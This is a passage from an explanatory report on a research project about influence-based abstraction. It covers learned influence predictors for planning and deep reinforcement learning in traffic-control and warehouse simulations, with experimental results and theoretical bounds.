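The planner compares the estimated error with a setting, λ, for how much accuracy the user will give up for speed. It generally uses the IALS when the error is below λ and the global simulator when it is above. It also has to keep trying both, because the accuracy of the AIP changes with training and with the situation. To handle this, He and colleagues treat the choice as a bandit problem, a standard model of choosing repeatedly between options of uncertain quality, and use an established rule that gives a bonus to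 options tried less often. Without that bonus, the planner often relied on an untrained AIP and performed poorly in the early episodes.

They first tested the method in the chair game with 65 agents and 100 simulations per decision. With moderate values of λ, the planner used the IALS more and more often and made decisions faster, with no clear drop in reward. Values of 1.5 and 3 made planning fast from the first episode but led to poor early decisions. After about ten episodes, a λ of 1 was nearly as fast and got much more reward. The higher values had produced too few global simulations to train the network well.

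The next experiments fixed the time per decision, at 1/64 of a second for the chair game and 1/16 for the nine-intersection grid, and compared the new method with POMCP using only the global simulator. At first, the new method ran fewer simulations than this baseline because estimating the AIP's error took time. As the AIP improved, the method ran more simulations and, with a suitable λ, earned more reward than the baseline. With a λ of 2 in the chair game, it ran many simulations from the start but took 20 episodes to overtake the baseline, so more simulations alone were evidently not enough.

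He and colleagues also found that the random exploration used in 2020 can produce misleading training data, because an agent that plans well encounters different situations from one that acts at random. In the traffic grid, they trained some networks on data from random actions and others on data that the self-improving simulator had collected while planning. They then used each network in an IALS without further training. Even with much less data, the networks trained on planning data led to better control than the others did with any amount tested.

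He and colleagues found further support for this explanation when they measured the networks' errors on situations that arose while POMCP planned with the global simulator. As networks trained on random data, their errors fell on similar random data but rose on these planning situations. For networks trained on planning data, errors fell on the planning situations too. An AIP's average error is therefore a useful guide only if the test data resemble the situations that the agent's policy will create.

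## Learned influence in reinforcement learning, and what the project delivered

The planning methods simulate possible futures before every action. In deep reinforcement learning, an agent instead trains a neural network as its policy by trial and error, often over millions of simulated steps. The trained agent can act without simulating anything, but training can take days if the simulator is slow. Miguel Suau, who worked with Oliehoek at Delft, led the development of three methods that apply influence-based abstraction to deep reinforcement learning. All three train policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps using only data from the current policy.

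### A more selective memory

Agents of this kind usually store their history in a recurrent network such as an LSTM (long short-term memory). Whatever an LSTM uses to choose the current action also enters its memory, even if it will never matter again. In *Influence-aware Memory Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Suau, He and colleagues (2019) proposed a network with two parts, known in the project as InfluenceNet. The recurrent part receives only the variables worth remembering, which roughly form the d-set, while a feedforward part with no memory receives the whole current observation. The network combines both outputs to choose an action. The team presented it at a NeurIPS workshop in 2020 and published a journal version in 2022.

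In the warehouse test, a robot collects items from shelves in a 7×7 grid. An order expires after eight steps, so the robot has to remember how long each item has been waiting, but not the whole route it has taken. The memory therefore receives only 24 of the 73 variables in the observation, those that record which items are waiting. In the traffic test, cars that leave an intersection drive around a loop, out of the agent's sight, and return 32 steps later. Here the memory receives 4 of the 30 variables.

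InfluenceNet clearly outperformed an LSTM in the warehouse. In traffic, both reached a similar level, but the LSTM took much longer. InfluenceNet beat a network without memory in the traffic test with only 8 recurrent units, while the best LSTM had 128. Suau and colleagues also tried a version that selected its own variables by passing the observation through a narrow layer before the memory. It scored 40.8 in the warehouse, compared with 41.0 for the version with hand-picked variables, and did slightly better than that version in traffic.

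Hand-picking the memory's inputs is not feasible in Atari games, because the important part of the screen keeps moving. Instead, an attention mechanism recalculates at every step which parts of the image to pass to the memory. To make memory necessary, the test blacks out each frame with a probability of one half. The comparison includes an LSTM and a feedforward network that sees the last eight frames at once. The table shows average final scores over three runs.

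| Game | Last eight frames | LSTM | InfluenceNet, fixed filter | InfluenceNet, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 26.6 | 21.3 | 26.2 | 83.1 |
| Pong | 18.1 | −20.3 | 19.7 | 20.1 |
| Space Invaders | 855 | 520 | 583 | 835 |
| Asteroids | 1,394 | 1,425 | 1,842 | 2,282 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,388 | 1,081 | 2,098 | 2,326 |

The fixed filter was enough to beat the LSTM in all five games, which supports dividing the network in two. But the large gain in Breakout came only with attention, which the LSTM did not have. A network shown eight frames did about as well as InfluenceNet in Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man.

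### Training one agent in a local simulator

The second method replaces the global simulator with an IALS during training. Suau, He and colleagues tested this in *Influence-Augmented Local Simulators*, a 2022 paper at the machine learning conference ICML. They used a simulated grid of 25 intersections, where the agent controlled one traffic light and sensor-based controllers ran the others. The agent aimed to maximise the average speed of cars at its intersection. The influence sources were four variables, one per incoming lane, recording whether a car was about to enter. The predictor estimated these from the positions of cars already in those lanes.

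The other test was a warehouse with 36 robots. Each robot collected items from the shelves around its own 5×5 region and shared each shelf with a neighbour. One robot learned, while the other 35 always went for the oldest item in their region. The learning robot could not see its neighbours, so the predictor had to estimate where they were. If the predictor placed a neighbour at an item, the simulator removed that item.

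In both tests, agents trained in the IALS for two million steps did as well as agents trained in the global simulator, and training them took about a third of the time. In the 2020 planning experiments, the IALS's advantage shrank as the planner got more time. Here, agents trained in the IALS did as well even when training in the global simulator ran to completion.

Suau and colleagues also tested whether the influence had to be learned, by replacing the traffic predictor with a fixed probability that a car enters each lane. With a probability of 0.1, agents did as well as with the learned predictor at one intersection and nearly as well at another, although the fixed value was a much less accurate prediction. That value was well informed, because cars enter the global simulator's grid at the same rate. A probability of 0.5 led to worse policies. In the warehouse, even fixed probabilities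 measured in the global simulator did not quite match the learned predictor. Neighbouring robots fetch old items first, and a robot can learn to leave those items alone only if its simulator reproduces that pattern.

The predictor may also need less memory than the exact method requires. Many learning agents remember only a limited number of recent steps. Suau and colleagues proved that a predictor with the same limit is enough to find the best policy such an agent can follow, if knowing the agent's earlier actions would not improve the prediction. They tested this in a warehouse where items always vanished after eight steps. Agents with memory needed a predictor with memory, while agents without memory did equally well with either kind.

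### Shortcuts that fail under a new policy

An exact influence point does not depend on the learning agent's policy, because the d-set accounts for the agent's effect on the outside world. A neural network trained on limited data has no such guarantee. Suau and colleagues give an example from traffic, where random control fills the roads with queues. When the light turns green, the queue moves up, and three steps later a new car appears at the edge of the local model. A predictor could learn to expect a car three steps after every green light, which works while the roads are jammed but fails once the agent has learned to keep traffic moving.

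To address this, they gave the predictor only the d-set, which here leaves out the lights. They proved that the correct prediction given the d-set is the same for every agent policy that uses only local information. The network can still be wrong about situations that were rare in its training data, and they recommended retraining it in those cases. The self-improving simulator of He and colleagues does this after every episode.

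Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) found in *Bad Habits* that policies can pick up false shortcuts too. In one of their mazes, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must walk to the goal of that colour. A trained agent takes a different route for each signal, so it can forget the signal and use its own location to choose a goal. This habit works until a patch of ice pushes the agent onto the other route.

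They call the problem policy confounding. Let Φ(s) be the part of the state s that the agent uses. A policy π confounds Φ if, for some state and action a,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a),

or if the same is true of the probabilities of what happens next. The left side is the reward in states that the policy visits. On the right, "do" means setting the variables in Φ(s) directly, so that the agent could be in any state that shares them. At the green goal, the left side is +1, because the agent only goes there after a green signal. The right side can be +1 or −1.

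PPO did worse and worse in the icy maze as it settled on its routes. DQN, which learns from stored experience, stayed optimal with room to store 100,000 steps but not with room for 10,000. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones solved the problem in this maze, but not in a task where the agent must fetch a key before opening a door. Suau and colleagues tested only small grid worlds and acknowledged that they had no complete solution.

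*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) offers a partial remedy. Many algorithms weight each action by its advantage, which is its value minus the average value of all situations that look the same to the agent. Suau proved that this reduces the weight of the most common combinations of state and action, so they are less likely to outweigh the rare ones that expose a false shortcut. In three simple environments, agents trained with advantages coped with departures from their usual routes, while agents trained with plain action values did not. However, PPO can develop bad habits even though it normally uses advantages. Suau found that details such as the amount of data in each update also matter.

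### Many agents learning in parallel

In the single-agent tests, all the other agents followed fixed policies. When every agent is learning, a change in one agent's policy can alter the influence on the others. *Distributed Influence-Augmented Local Simulators for Parallel MARL in Large Networked Systems* (Suau, He and colleagues, NeurIPS 2022) gives each agent its own IALS and predictor. The agents train in parallel for a set number of steps. The global simulator then runs with their current policies to collect new data for retraining the predictors, and the cycle repeats.

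The predictors become outdated between updates. The paper argues that this is often harmless, because many combinations of policies produce the same or similar influence. Suppose two influence points differ by an L1 error of at most ξ, averaged over the local histories that fit the agent's observations. With n steps left and rewards of at most |R| in size, any policy's values under the two differ by at most |R|n(n + 1)ξ/2. If the best action always beats the others by more than twice this amount, the same policy is optimal under both. Like the earlier loss bounds, this guarantee is weak. With ten steps left, |R| = 1 and ξ = 0.1, the values could differ by up to 5.5, so the guarantee applies only if the best action is better by more than 11.

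Outdated predictors may even help learning. When agents learn together in one simulator, each agent's environment keeps changing, and the agent may adapt to a neighbour's temporary mistakes. Fixed predictors keep each agent's environment stable between updates, even if somewhat inaccurate.

Suau and colleagues trained 4, 25, 49 and 100 agents for four million steps in traffic grids and warehouses of matching sizes. The table gives training times for the update schedules that worked best. These were every million steps in traffic and only once, at the start, in the warehouse.

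| Training time in hours | 4 agents | 25 agents | 49 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, global simulator | 7.2 | 47.0 | 105.4 | 261.1 |
| Traffic, distributed IALS | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| Warehouse, global simulator | 14.8 | 97.0 | 208.2 | 468.5 |
| Warehouse, distributed IALS | 2.2 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 6.7 |

For 100 agents, the distributed method was 44 times faster than the global simulator in traffic and 70 times faster in the warehouse. These ratios use projected times for the global simulator, because the computing cluster stopped every job after a week. Much of the speed comes from parallel computing. The 100 traffic agents trained for 3.7 hours in 100 processes, or 370 process-hours, so a team with only a few processors would save far less time. The distributed method also needed more memory, about 20.8 gigabytes in total for the 100 warehouse robots compared with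 0.6 for the global simulator, though several machines can share the load.

Agents trained in separate simulators also learned better policies. Those trained together in the global simulator often got stuck with poor ones, especially in the warehouse, where neighbours compete for the same items. Suau and colleagues did not compare their method with others designed to stabilise simultaneous learning, because they judged that those methods could not handle problems this large.

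In traffic, training the predictors only once led to worse policies than updating them every million steps. In the warehouse, training them once was enough, and updating them every 100,000 steps hurt performance. The warehouse predictors trained once were highly inaccurate by the end, yet the agents' policies were as good as when the predictors were updated every 500,000 or one million steps. Untrained predictors led to poor policies in both tests, so agents needed some information about their neighbours' behaviour, though it didn't always have to be up to date. Prediction error is therefore a less reliable guide to policy quality here than in the single-agent tests by Congeduti and her co-authors.

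### What the methods still need

Both simulator methods need someone to choose the influence sources and build an accurate local simulator. Suau and colleagues argue that some knowledge of the domain is usually enough to identify the sources, and that good simulators already exist for many systems. Their predictors also assume that the sources are independent of one another given the history. The researchers state that this assumption holds in both of their tests, but it would fail if one neighbouring traffic light released cars into two lanes at once.

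InfluenceNet can select its own variables, and the project's final report on CORDIS cites it as evidence that agents can learn AIPs from experience without an exact model. This evidence is indirect, because InfluenceNet learns what to remember but isn't required to predict influence sources. The most direct support comes from the traffic test, where a separate network could reconstruct the hidden cars from the agent's internal activity.

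Training the predictors still requires data from the global simulator. The traffic predictors needed 80,000 samples, far fewer than the four million steps used to train the agents. Collecting the data and training the predictors takes longer as the system grows. It took about four minutes for the smallest grid and 2.2 of the 5.9 hours with 100 intersections. Suau and colleagues suggest that future methods could estimate directly how a change in policy alters the influence, without running the global simulator again.

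A team without a local simulator would have to learn one from experience. Standard guarantees for learned models assume that samples are independent, but Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022), in *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, showed that abstraction can make them dependent. In their counter-example, the agent sees both state 1 and state 2 as A. State 1 leads to B with probability 0.6 and to C with probability 0.4, and for state 2 these probabilities are reversed. B always leads back to state 1, and C to state 2.

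Starting in state 1, the agent goes from A to B with probability 0.6 the first time and 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 the second time. If the samples were independent, it would go to B both times with probability 0.6 × 0.52 = 0.312. The true probability is 0.36, because going to B the first time returns the agent to state 1. An agent that remembered whether it had come from B or C would avoid the problem. A d-set would preserve this kind of information, but a model with a cruder memory might not.

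Starre and colleagues restored the guarantee using inequalities for martingales, which allow samples to depend on earlier ones as long as each sample's error averages zero given the past. Their bound requires roughly four times as many samples as the standard one for the same accuracy and confidence. They then proved that R-MAX, a classic learning algorithm, still learns efficiently when the merged states behave similarly, with a possible loss that grows with the differences between those states.

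### The final report and the original aims

According to the final report, the team published 42 papers, 23 of them in leading AI and machine learning venues, and met its objectives "to a large extent". The project's publication list on CORDIS has 45 entries, including preprints and a few duplicates. Ten have "influence" in the title, while others cover different subjects, such as symmetry in reinforcement learning and analogue circuit design. The report also cites a 2020 method by Aleksander Czechowski and Oliehoek, in which agents plan using learned models of their teammates, as evidence that complex agents can be reasonably predictable.

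Under the grant, the project was to test its methods on an entire city and a large warehouse. The largest traffic test had 100 intersections, and the largest warehouse test had 100 robots. The distributed method trained every light in the network, which goes beyond the grant's example of planning for one intersection. But the network was a regular grid of identical intersections rather than a map of a real city. Each warehouse robot stayed in its own small region and affected its neighbours only by taking items from shared shelves.

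Another goal of the grant was near-optimal decisions. In the large tests, Suau and colleagues compared their policies with policies trained in the global simulator and with hand-designed controllers. Their policies were competitive, but these comparisons don't measure how close they were to optimal.

### Work since the project ended

When the project ended in January 2023, the team was still working on practical ways to learn AIPs, a subject that Congeduti took further in her 2026 dissertation. In *Learning to Focus*, De Dios Allegue, He and Oliehoek (2025) draw on influence-based abstraction more loosely. They cite it as a way to identify the part of the history that matters, but they modify an existing agent, UniZero, rather than train an influence predictor. UniZero predicts the results of its actions using a transformer, the type of network behind large language models.

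A transformer has to learn which past steps are relevant, which is difficult with little data. De Dios Allegue and colleagues tried narrowing its focus with either a learned cut-off, beyond which the network ignores earlier steps, or a bell-shaped weighting that favours steps around a learned distance in the past. They tested both on 26 Atari games with 100,000 training steps per game. The bell-shaped weighting raised the mean score from 0.13 to 0.23, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance, and improved the results in 19 games. MuZero, the older agent on which UniZero builds, still did far better in some games, including Boxing and Demon Attack.

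The cut-off gave inconsistent results because, unlike a d-set, it often removed useful information.
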